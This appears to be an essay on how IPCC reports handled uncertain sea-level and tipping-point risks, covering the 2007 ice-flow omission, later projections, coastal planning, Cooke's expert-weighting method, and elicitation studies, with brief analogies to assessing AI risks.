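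Government officials and journalists mostly read the IPCC's short *Summary for Policymakers*. A table on page 13 gives the sea-level figures alongside the temperature projections. The temperature columns are headed "best estimate" and "likely range", while the sea-level column is headed "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". On the next page, the *Summary* says that faster ice flow could add 0.1 to 0.2 metres, that "larger values cannot be excluded", and that too little was known to give a best estimate or an upper bound. Three pages later, it adds that there was no consensus on how large the effect might be.

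The caveat appeared in three places, where a careful reader could have found it, but the largest figure near it was 59 cm. Some articles reported that the IPCC had lowered its upper figure from 88 cm in the 2001 report to 59 cm, and others reported a drop to 43 cm.

Rahmstorf's RealClimate post shows why it was wrong to compare the 2001 upper figure of 88 cm with the 2007 figure of 59 cm. The 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, so the comparable figure from 2001 was 70 cm. The 2001 range also ran about five years longer, which added 5 cm, and covered 95% of results rather than 90%, which added another 3 cm. With these differences removed, the upper figure fell from 62 cm to 59 cm. Scientists had also become less sure about the ice sheets, even though the published range had narrowed. In 2001 the IPCC had considered instability in West Antarctica "very unlikely" during the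 century, and new observations had since undermined that view.

The German delegation had proposed taking the 3 cm of ice flow out of the table and discussing all of it in the text, so that readers could see what the range covered. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors could not recalculate the figures quickly enough. The change would have made the table more consistent, but I doubt it would have helped with the headlines, since the upper figure would have been slightly lower still.

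The IPCC made a first correction that November, in the synthesis of its three volumes. *Climate Change 2007* states in its summary that the upper values "are not to be considered upper bounds for sea level rise". This was much plainer than the column heading, but it still gave coastal engineers no higher figure to work with.

### The dispute over consensus

Two months earlier, Oppenheimer and colleagues had argued in *Science* that the problem lay in the IPCC's emphasis on agreement. This emphasis had been useful while governments still needed convincing that people were warming the planet, but once governments accepted that, they needed to know about the more extreme possibilities. Authors who have to agree tend to settle on the expected outcome and set aside processes that their models lack, because they disagree about them. Policymakers then anchor on the remaining numbers, while the qualifications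 stay in the long chapters or become cryptic in the summary.

Their precedent was ozone depletion, which scientists had projected since 1974 from reactions between gases. Most researchers discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all models omitted them. In 1985 other scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which those surface reactions turned out to explain. Some scientists had worried about these reactions beforehand, but the assessments had generally played down the uncertainty.

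Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have drawn on observed trends and expert elicitation where the models failed. They also suggested publishing more short reports on particular dangers, perhaps from competing teams, and full assessments no more than once a decade.

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter by five of the 2007 report's authors, including Solomon and Alley, called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. According to *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response*, on the website Skeptical Science, they pointed out that the report had stated openly that experts could not agree on the size of the effect. In the report's summary, the authors explained that they left the effect out because the published literature offered no basis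 for including it, which implies that an unsupported number would have been worse than none.

Researchers later interviewed the people involved. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options the writing team had. They could have used the flawed ice-sheet models with a warning, published several rough estimates side by side, called their total a probable lower bound, or assumed that ice would keep flowing at its recent rate. The team chose the last option, and several members told the interviewers that it was the best judgement possible with the information they had. Methods for making rough estimates were only just emerging, and the relevant papers missed the IPCC's deadline, although the team had seen some of the results.

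I find the lower-bound option hard to dismiss. It was not strictly accurate, because ice flow could also slow down, but the authors calculated that this would reduce the rise by only 2 cm. The option required no new research, and "at least" would have been hard to present as good news in a headline.

The interviews only partly support the charge about consensus. In another study from the same project, *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), the interviewees never mentioned pressure to agree. New observations had broken up the earlier consensus, and changes in the writing teams and chapter structure made it harder to replace. But disagreement among experts did not oblige Working Group I to leave the number out, since other IPCC teams had published wide ranges despite limited agreement. The team that assessed how strongly the climate responds to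 carbon dioxide showed the full spread of estimates, and Working Group II gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution with a statement of confidence.

### How later reports brought the outcome back

In its 2013 report, Working Group I projected that sea level would rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 if emissions stayed high. The range covered the middle 90% of model results, but the group called it only "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) to allow for processes that the models might have missed. The group also warned that the collapse of Antarctic ice resting on bedrock below sea level could push the rise above this range. It stated with medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre during the century.

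Three years later, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published simulations in which Antarctica alone raised sea level by more than a metre by 2100. They were trying to explain why the sea had stood 5 to 20 metres higher about three million years ago, when temperatures were up to 3°C above today's. In their model, meltwater splits the floating ice shelves apart, which exposes tall ice cliffs that then collapse. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025), in *Brief communication*, note that nobody has observed this process at Antarctica's present ice shelves, so there was little evidence to constrain the speed of collapse in the model.

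In its 2019 special report on the ocean and the frozen parts of the Earth, the IPCC raised the likely range to 0.61–1.10 metres, mainly because it expected more ice loss from Antarctica. It left out the collapse of ice cliffs and wrote, with low confidence, that ice-sheet instability could take the rise substantially above that range.

In 2021 Working Group I gave two separate results. It projected a likely rise of 0.63–1.01 metres under very high emissions, based on processes it understood with at least medium confidence. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. The second result drew on simulations that included cliff collapse and a study based on structured expert judgement, in which researchers score experts on test questions and weight their judgements by those scores. Working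 Group I showed this higher outcome as a dashed line on the same chart as the ordinary projections.

| Report | Scenario | Period and baseline | Projected rise | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Highest emissions (A1FI) | 2090–2099, compared with 1980–1999 | 0.26–0.59 m (0.18–0.59 m across all six scenarios) | No likelihood; faster ice flow excluded |
| 2013 | High emissions (RCP8.5) | 2100, compared with 1986–2005 | 0.52–0.98 m | Likely, medium confidence |
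| 2019 | High emissions (RCP8.5) | 2100, compared with 1986–2005 | 0.61–1.10 m | Likely, medium confidence |
| 2021 | Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) | 2100, compared with 1995–2014 | 0.63–1.01 m | Likely, medium confidence |
| 2021, stated separately | Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) | 2100, compared with 1995–2014 | Approaching 2 m | Cannot be ruled out, low confidence |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2007 range stops about five years earlier than the others and the 2021 figures use a later baseline, which lowers them by about 3 cm.

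The 2021 wording is close to that of 2007, when the IPCC wrote that larger values could not be excluded. But the later statement gives a number, a date, an emissions scenario and a level of confidence, and readers can see it next to the main range. It still gives no likelihood. Lipscomb and colleagues explain that the IPCC had low confidence in cliff collapse because scientists have no accepted theory of how it works and little evidence that it has ever happened. Assigning it a probability would have broken the IPCC's own rules. The two sets of projections move further apart with time. By 2150 the 83rd percentile, which five in six projected outcomes stay below, is 1.9 metres for the better-understood processes and 4.8 metres when the others are included.

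### What coastal planners did with the high figures

Some planners adopted high figures well before 2021. In 2017 several US government agencies published an "Extreme" scenario of 2.5 metres by 2100. They based it on a statistical curve that researchers had fitted to the IPCC's 2013 results and an expert survey. The curve gave a 0.1% chance of exceeding 2.45 metres. The agencies added that DeConto and Pollard's simulations could significantly raise that estimate of the probability.

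Local reports gave higher figures. Advisers to the city of Boston put the maximum possible rise there at 3.2 metres. California's 2018 guidance set 3.1 metres for San Francisco, to be used for any structure whose failure would seriously affect public health, safety or the environment. Southeast Florida chose 2.61 metres.

Later research lowered the high estimates. DeConto, Pollard and others revised their simulations in 2021 and found that Antarctica would contribute half a metre or less this century, even with collapsing cliffs. In 2024 another team added cliff collapse to three different ice-sheet models and found that the ice tended to thin and stabilise. By then the US agencies had dropped their 2.5-metre scenario and kept one of 2.0 metres. California's high figure rose from 1.4 metres in 2013 to 3.1 metres, then fell to 2.0 metres.

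Lipscomb and colleagues, one of whom works for San Francisco's water utility, think these changes served planners badly. They propose that governments pay for near-term construction only to prepare for outcomes that a diverse group of experts supports with medium or high confidence. Suppose engineers design a levee for a rise of 1.0 metre, with the option of raising it later for 1.5 metres, and a new low-confidence paper then puts the possible rise at 3 metres. The engineers may as well change the contingency plan if preparing for 3 metres costs about the same as preparing for 1.5, but they probably should not if it means buying much more land now.

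New Zealand's planners have used the IPCC's two sets of projections in roughly this way. Their 2024 guidance uses a high scenario of 1.1 metres, from the medium-confidence set, as the main stress test. They reserve the low-confidence set for further tests of long-lived coastal development and plans for retreat. Their high scenario was 1.05 metres in 2017, so it hardly changed, while California's more than doubled and then fell by a third.

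Lipscomb and colleagues also argue that the 2-metre figure is now too high. They rely partly on a 2022 study that added up the largest contributions its authors considered physically plausible with 5°C of warming: 0.36 metres from expanding seawater, 0.27 from glaciers, 0.29 from Greenland, 0.59 from Antarctica and 0.04 from water stored on land. The total is 1.55 metres if all the contributions reach these values together, and 1.27 metres if they vary independently. Based on this study and the newer ice-cliff models, they think scientists can rule out a rise of more than 1.5 metres by 2100 with medium confidence.

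They may well be right, and the evidence since 2016 has mostly supported them. But the total includes only processes that scientists have thought of and judged plausible. The IPCC's 2001 judgment about West Antarctica had the same limitation, and it lasted about six years. Such an error is tolerable for a levee that engineers can raise later, but it might not be for a new town on low ground, where a planner would have reason to keep considering the 2-metre case.

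California's experience gives some support to the 2007 authors' defence, because the state adopted a high, weakly supported number as official guidance and then had to withdraw it. However, its planners had put speculative results into a single high-end figure, without the distinction the IPCC later made between a range to plan with and an outcome to test plans against.

### Why readers treat an omission as zero

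The 2007 range was a sum of contributions, so leaving out fast ice loss had the same effect as setting it to zero, although the 2007 report never said that such loss was impossible. An engineer who built a sea wall for 0.59 metres was acting as if the probability of faster ice flow were zero, even if the engineer had read the caveat and believed it. To plan for faster flow, the engineer would have needed a number from outside the table.

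The 2007 report included an illustrative 10 to 20 cm for faster ice loss, which would have raised the top of the range to nearly 0.8 metres. The IPCC could have printed this higher figure in a second column, with a note that it could not judge the figure's likelihood. The figure would have looked low beside the 2021 one, and some readers would have anchored on it, but they would have seen that the range depended on an assumption about ice.

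AI assessors face a similar choice about layout. If their main table covers only the harms they can count, and an AI-assisted pandemic appears in a paragraph on the next page, officials who work from the table will budget nothing for the pandemic. The assessors could instead give it its own row and leave the likelihood blank. Filling in the size of the harm would be harder than it was for sea level. The IPCC could write "approaching 2 metres" because researchers had simulated ice sheets and asked experts for estimates in the same unit. For loss of control, nobody has a comparable model, and experts do not agree on what unit to use.

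## Structured expert judgement: the ice-sheet elicitations

Some of the evidence behind the IPCC's 2-metre outcome came from 22 glaciologists who met in Washington and near London in early 2018. The meetings were an expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting probabilities or estimates from experts. The organisers weighted each expert's answers by that expert's test scores, as structured expert judgement requires.

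Specialists often misjudge how much they know, which is the main reason for testing them. Roger Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports on 530 experts from 49 studies. Only 140 of the experts gave ranges that would pass an ordinary statistical test of accuracy. Cooke, a mathematician, developed the scoring method in the 1980s. He calls it the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that data can support or undermine, as in classical statistics.

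### Cooke's method step by step

1. For every unknown quantity, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These quantiles create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
2. The experts do the same for a set of seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One question in the ice-sheet work asked how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10, in kilograms per square metre. Hardly anyone would know this by heart, but a good assessor knows how wide a range to give.
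3. The analysts count how many true answers fell in each interval and calculate a calibration score. This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.
4. They also calculate an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. They measure it against a flat distribution over a range that covers all the experts' answers, plus a margin. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.
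5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets zero. The combined result is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

With the cut-off in place, experts maximise their long-run expected weight only by stating what they believe. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value, so analysts usually choose the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

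### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first, the true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in the four intervals. The second is overconfident, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. To compare the counts with the expected shares, Cooke uses the statistic

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. For the first expert, D = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)], which is about 1.5. The empty interval adds nothing. For a perfectly calibrated expert, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and values of 1.5 or more turn up about 68% of the time.

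| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | D | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The overconfident expert's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten. Suppose these ranges were also much narrower, giving the expert an information score of 2 against the first expert's 1. The weights are then about 0.0036 and 0.68, so the overconfident expert gets about half a percent of the total. A cut-off of 0.01 would exclude this expert entirely. Excessive caution also lowers the calibration score. An expert whose ranges caught all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score 0.55, whereas one who missed once at each end would score 0.83.

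The method is limited for tail risks because the calibration score depends on how often the truth exceeds an expert's 95% quantile, not on how far, and the experts give no value beyond that quantile. With a flat background distribution, the analysts spread the last 5% of probability evenly up to the top of the common range, which depends on the highest answer anyone gave and the margin the analysts chose. A figure for the 99th percentile therefore depends a good deal on this convention. Testing experts on one-in-a-thousand events would take thousands of seed questions, since even a well-calibrated expert would see only about one such event per thousand questions.

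### The surveys of 2010 and 2012

In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) used the method to fill the gap the IPCC had left in 2007. They invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts estimated how fast each ice sheet (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) would be raising sea level by 2100, given the warming they expected. Their pooled estimate of that warming was about 3.5°C.

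The combined median was 5.4 mm a year, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would climb steadily from its recent level of 0.9 mm and calculated a total of 29 cm by 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The IPCC had given a figure of zero for its highest scenario in 2007.

They used only four seed questions and acknowledged that more would have been better. Four questions can hardly distinguish a careful expert from an overconfident one. Under Cooke's formula, an expert whose range missed the true value on two of the four, once too high and once too low, would still get a respectable calibration score of 0.25. Missing in the same proportions over 16 questions would give a score of about 0.001.

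The choice of weights changed one of the main answers. Bamber and Aspinall asked how likely it was that the recent ice loss was part of a long-term trend rather than natural variability. With equal weights, the average answer was about 60% in both years. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012, so in the first survey a long-term trend was more likely than not under one method and less likely than not under the other. Bamber and Aspinall concluded that the experts were extremely uncertain, which seems the only safe reading.

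The analysts also shaped the upper tail by fitting a lognormal curve to the pooled quantiles and by assuming how closely the ice sheets would vary together. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, which fed expert assessments into an Antarctic ice-sheet model, tried three different curves. Its projections depended considerably on the choice of curve, especially in the tails.

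### The 2018 workshops

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Cooke, repeated the exercise with more care in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They chose active researchers, 13 to meet in Washington and nine in London, and asked them 16 seed questions. Nine other invited experts were unable or unwilling to attend.

Each workshop lasted two days. The experts discussed the questions together, then spent six to eight hours answering them alone. They estimated snowfall, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea for each ice sheet, for four dates between 2050 and 2300, and for warming of 2°C or 5°C by 2100. They gave three quantiles for each of the resulting 72 quantities. On the second day they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, but few did.

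| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 95th percentile | Total sea-level rise, median | Total sea-level rise, 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 238 cm |

The totals add other researchers' projections for warming seawater, glaciers and water stored on land to the ice-sheet estimates. All these probabilities are conditional on the warming, so the last row gives a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres if the world warms by 5°C, but doesn't estimate how likely 5°C is. The upper tail lengthens quickly after 2100. In the warmer scenario, the ice sheets' median contribution by 2200 is 1.3 metres and the 95th percentile is 7.5 metres.

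Uncertainty had grown since the earlier survey. In the closest available comparison, the 95th percentile for 2°C of warming was 73 cm, not far below the 84 cm that the 2012 panel gave for about 3.5°C. Bamber and colleagues call this negative learning, in which research makes a problem look more complicated and the ranges widen.

The experts also judged whether bad outcomes would occur together, which most elicitations leave out. If discharge from Greenland exceeded an expert's 95% quantile, how likely was runoff to exceed its own? The answer would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but an expert who thinks the same extreme warmth drives both will give a much higher figure. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The Gaussian dependence model, a common shortcut, assumes that such links vanish in the far tail, even between strongly correlated quantities.

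### How much the weights changed

The organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread a definition or a baseline. The calibration scores of the other 20 ranged from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million, according to the supplement by Bamber and colleagues. Eight experts, six from the Washington workshop and two from London, passed the cut-off of 0.01. A higher cut-off had the best combined score but would have kept only two experts, so the organisers chose 0.01 to have both workshops represented. The two who would have passed the higher cut-off still had 58% of the weight.

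Three comparisons show how weighting affected the upper tail. All three exclude continued ice loss at the 2000–2010 rate, which the 178 cm figure above includes.

| 95th percentile of the ice-sheet contribution by 2100 | Equal weights | Performance weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot study, 3°C of warming | 112 cm | 72 cm |
| 2018 workshops, 5°C, eight experts who passed | 179 cm | 170 cm |
| 2024 reanalysis, 5°C, processes treated as independent | 173 cm | 148 cm |

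In the pilot, which drew on experts from the 2012 round, the equal-weight result used all nine participants and the weighted result used only two. That comparison includes the full effect of the cut-off, and the weighted estimate was more than a third lower. In the second row, both columns use only the eight experts who passed, so the 9 cm gap excludes any effect of dropping the other twelve. Bamber and colleagues report that giving all 20 equal weight would make the 90% ranges very roughly twice as wide as those from the two-expert combination.

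The third row comes from Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. Adding the experts' views on which processes would go to extremes together raised the weighted figure from 148 to 165 cm, cancelling about two-thirds of the reduction from weighting.

The same reanalysis shows that experts whose judgements are pooled into a single curve can disagree widely. The two most heavily weighted experts expected average contributions of 79 cm and 43 cm in the 5°C scenario. Among the eight who passed, one put the 95th percentile just below 1 metre and another put it at 2.1 metres. A city that planned for the pooled figure would be relying on a compromise between experts who had all passed the test but whose estimates differed by about a factor of two.

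### Delphi and SHELF

Many organisers collect expert estimates without scoring the experts, as in the Delphi method, which *We're only in it for the knowledge* lists among the first formal elicitation methods. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but the summaries tend to draw their answers towards the middle.

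In the Sheffield method, known as SHELF, experts also begin with private estimates. They then discuss the evidence with a trained facilitator and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after listening to them. The discussion brings out the reasons behind each estimate, and a good facilitator can stop a dominant member from deciding the result. The experts still have to negotiate a single distribution, though, and discussion aimed at consensus can reduce the probability given to extreme outcomes, as the reviewers of the IPCC's procedures warned in 2010.

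Both methods avoid having to find good seed questions, which may be reason enough to choose one of them when a subject has few measurable quantities. But nobody learns which members of the group are overconfident. If most of them are, which Cooke's database suggests is common, several rounds of discussion may only lead them to agree on a range that is too narrow.

### Whether weighting predicts better

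A weighted combination should do well on the seed questions that set its weights, so a fair test needs other questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used 80% of the seed questions in each of the database's 49 studies to set the weights and the remaining 20% to score the result. They repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits.

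Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in five million tries. The margin depended mostly on how well calibrated the panel's best expert was. If that expert was well calibrated, weighting roughly doubled the combined score. Otherwise, it added about 20%.

However, the combined score multiplies calibration by information, and the weighted results scored higher because of their information. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues reasonably accept this small loss of calibration in exchange for much narrower ranges. A government worried mainly about being surprised by a catastrophe might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

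Cooke and colleagues also tested whether good scores reflect lasting skill or luck, by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. If luck explained the scores, the spread between good and bad members should have been the same in the shuffled panels as in the real ones. It was not, and the odds against the difference being chance ranged from a million to one to a trillion to one. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on questions like the seed questions.

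Equal weighting is much worse when it averages the end points of experts' ranges instead of their probability distributions. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the end points produces a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers plausible, whereas averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, argued that a published critique of the 2013 survey had in effect averaged the end points. In 18 of 33 studies, results obtained by averaging end points failed the usual 5% test of calibration. Bamber and colleagues did accept one of the critique's concerns, that analysts could reasonably have fitted other curves to the experts' quantiles.

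Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that most of the remaining disagreement about how to combine judgements is about the merits of performance weights. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a review of elicitation for medical decisions, found little empirical support for almost any choice of method, which counts against the alternatives to performance weights as well. Cooke provides the most extensive evidence described here, but he invented the method he was testing. His held-out questions were also still seed questions, and no one can yet score the ice-sheet panels' estimates for 2100.

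### When elicitation is a mistake

Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on expert elicitation, warned about its misuse in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He thinks organisers should use it only when even the best available research will leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. He considers it neither cheap nor a substitute for research. The 2018 workshops support the first point, since they required four days of meetings and a set of purpose-made seed questions, and two experts' answers were still unusable because of misunderstandings.

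Morgan also points out that some topics have no experts in the relevant sense, because nobody has the knowledge to support predictions. People with impressive titles will usually answer anyway, and their answers will look as precise as a glaciologist's. He discusses overconfidence, why likelihood words are inadequate without numbers, and when it makes sense to combine experts' estimates. Combining them makes sense when experts agree on how the system works but differ over the size of an effect. If they hold incompatible theories, the average may describe a world that none of them believes in, and a decision maker would learn more from the separate estimates.

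### Events without precedent

The most serious objection to Cooke's method is that accuracy on the seed questions may not carry over to the real ones. Organisers weighted the 2018 experts by their answers about quantities that someone could look up, then used those weights for the possible collapse of ice sheets over three centuries, which nobody has observed. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* accepts that expert probabilities are valuable when organisers can calibrate them against known data, but notes that this is hard for unprecedented phenomena driven by poorly understood processes. It also cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that what experts know about future sea level is compatible with too many probability distributions to justify choosing one.

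Early research on the classical model gives the objection some support. Experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores on questions from their own field, so organisers now write specialist questions. Skill may likewise not carry over completely from questions about the last decade's ice measurements to questions about the ice sheets in 2200.

Seed questions also cannot detect an error that the whole panel shares. Bamber and colleagues think the high estimates of 2018 probably reflected recent studies, including DeConto and Pollard's 2016 simulations of collapsing ice cliffs. DeConto was one of the Washington participants, and he and his co-authors lowered their estimate in 2021. An expert could have been perfectly calibrated on all 16 seed questions and still have relied on the same paper as everyone else. Neither performance weighting nor inviting more glaciologists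 who had read that paper would have corrected for this shared reliance.

The objection would be stronger for AI assessors. A glaciologist's seed and target questions at least concern the same ice, governed by the same physics. AI assessors could write seed questions about the number of fraud reports next quarter or the next model's score on a virology test, and learn the answers within months. These would be good preparation for forecasting present harms, but loss of control would depend on systems that do not exist yet and on how people respond to them.

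The test is still useful, because the organisers can learn more from a failure than from a pass. If an expert's 90% ranges miss most of the measurable facts in their own field, the organisers have good reason to doubt that expert's ranges for anything more speculative. A pass shows that the expert can judge their own uncertainty where data exist, but the organisers would still need to see the reasoning behind an estimate for an event that has never happened.

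## Tipping points and extreme warming in IPCC reports

Since 2001 the IPCC has shown present harms and possible catastrophes on a single chart. The vertical axis shows global warming, and each of the five columns covers one of the IPCC's "reasons for concern". One column is for extreme weather, which already kills people every year, and another is for large-scale singular events, such as the loss of an ice sheet or the shutdown of a major ocean current. The chart is probably the closest precedent for an AI assessment that puts counted harms and tail risks in one framework.

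### How authors colour the chart

The other three columns cover threats to unique ecosystems and cultures, the uneven distribution of harm, and total damage worldwide. Each column runs from white (undetectable risk) through yellow (moderate) and red (high) to purple (very high), so people call the charts "burning embers". A column turns yellow at the temperature where scientists can detect damage and attribute it to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red means severe and widespread damage. Purple, which the IPCC added in 2014, means severe damage that is hard to reverse or keeps recurring, with little scope for adaptation.

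Authors assign the colours by judgement rather than by a formula. They read the studies for a column, estimate the temperature range over which the risk moves from one level to the next, and give each transition a confidence level. For its 2019 report on land, the IPCC used a formal procedure that drew on the Delphi and Sheffield methods. Unlike Cooke's method, this procedure did not test the authors on questions with known answers.

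The warming thresholds for singular events have fallen a long way. In 2001 the IPCC thought such events were unlikely below 2°C of warming above the 1990 level, might start to emerge at 4–5°C, and were "relatively plausible" only for sustained warming of 8–10°C. Later reports measure warming from pre-industrial times, which would make these figures about 0.6°C higher.

| Report | Risk becomes moderate | Risk becomes high |
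| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 1.6°C | about 4°C |
| 2018 | 1°C | 2.5°C |
| 2022 | 0.7–1°C | 1.5–2.5°C |

The 2022 report also put the change from high to very high risk at 2.5–4°C. The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* says the report assigned high confidence to the first transition, medium confidence to the second and low confidence to the third, because sea-level rise is so uncertain at higher temperatures.

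New evidence about the West Antarctic ice sheet explains part of the fall, and the contents of the column probably explain another part. In 2022 the column covered ice sheets, the Amazon forest and coral reefs, and reefs were already dying. Since yellow only requires detectable damage, a column that includes reefs will turn yellow earlier than one limited to ice sheets. A yellow column therefore doesn't mean that an ice sheet has started to collapse.

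The chart doesn't need a forecast of emissions, because every judgement is conditional on a temperature. An official can look across at 2°C and see which columns are red. But the colours show roughly the temperature at which a risk becomes severe, not how much harm it would do, so two red columns could differ a hundredfold in deaths.

AI assessors would also have to find a variable for the axis. Temperature suits climate risks because nearly all of them get worse as the world warms. Capability is the obvious candidate for AI, but the amount of fraud may depend more on how many criminals use cheap tools than on what the best model can do. An AI chart might need two axes, which would make it much less simple.

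### Asking experts about tipping points

Many of the singular events involve a tipping point, which the IPCC (2025) defines as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". In the simplest mathematical version, a slow outside change pushes a system from one of its two stable states to the other.

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, may work this way. The water cools in the far north, becomes denser and sinks, and more salty water flows in behind it. Meltwater from Greenland makes the surface fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. Then less salt arrives from the south, which makes the surface fresher still. Beyond some point, the circulation could keep weakening even if the supply of meltwater stopped growing. At a meeting summarised in the World Meteorological Organization's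 *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the physicist Thomas Stocker said scientists had considered this kind of sudden change since a simple model of the deep ocean in 1961.

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked experts how likely five tipping points were. These were a near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, the melting of Greenland's ice, the disintegration of West Antarctica's ice, the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific. Of the 52 experts who filled in the questionnaire in 2005–06, 43 gave probabilities for the events they knew about and nine declined to give any.

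Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. An expert who answers 10% to 60% would pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and would sell that bet for 60 cents or more, but would not trade at prices in between. An answer of 0% to 100% means complete ignorance. The format suits deep uncertainty because experts can report a concern without claiming to know how likely it is. A third of the intervals were at least 50 percentage points wide.

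The question was whether warming by 2200 would trigger each change, meaning start it or make it inevitable. The change itself could take centuries longer, so the results don't contradict the IPCC's 2007 report, which did not consider abrupt changes likely in the 21st century.

Kriegler and colleagues then used the pooled answers to calculate the lowest possible probability that at least one of the five changes would be triggered. That probability depends on how the changes are linked. Five events with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance of producing at least one if they are independent, but only 10% if they always occur together. The experts had therefore also estimated how much one change would raise or lower the chance of another. Most of them saw some effect in 12 of the 20 possible pairs, and in seven of those they expected the first change to make the second more likely.

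| Warming above the 2000 level | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, weights allowed to vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4°C | 69% | 56% |

For the last column, the analysts let each expert's weight vary between zero and twice the average, and chose the combination that gave the lowest result. The upper bounds were close to 100% in almost every case, so the cautious estimate for 2–4°C was between 16% and 100%. That range is very imprecise, but it shows that these experts did not regard tipping as a remote possibility. A government could act on the 16% lower bound without waiting for a more precise estimate.

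The experts who volunteered may have been more worried about tipping points than their colleagues, and a questionnaire about disasters can itself lead people to assign those disasters some probability. The experts could answer zero, which helps with the second problem. The lower bound they gave for the probability was zero in 71% of cases for the smallest warming, 33% for the middle range and 10% for the largest. But the experts rated their own expertise, and nobody checked their calibration, so the results deserve less weight than those of the 2018 ice-sheet workshops.

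Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, asked at what temperature each system would tip. They reviewed more than 200 papers and identified 16 systems, nine of them important for the whole planet and seven for particular regions. Five of the estimates are these:

| System | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time the change would take |
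| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | about 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | about 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | about 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | about 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | about 50 years |

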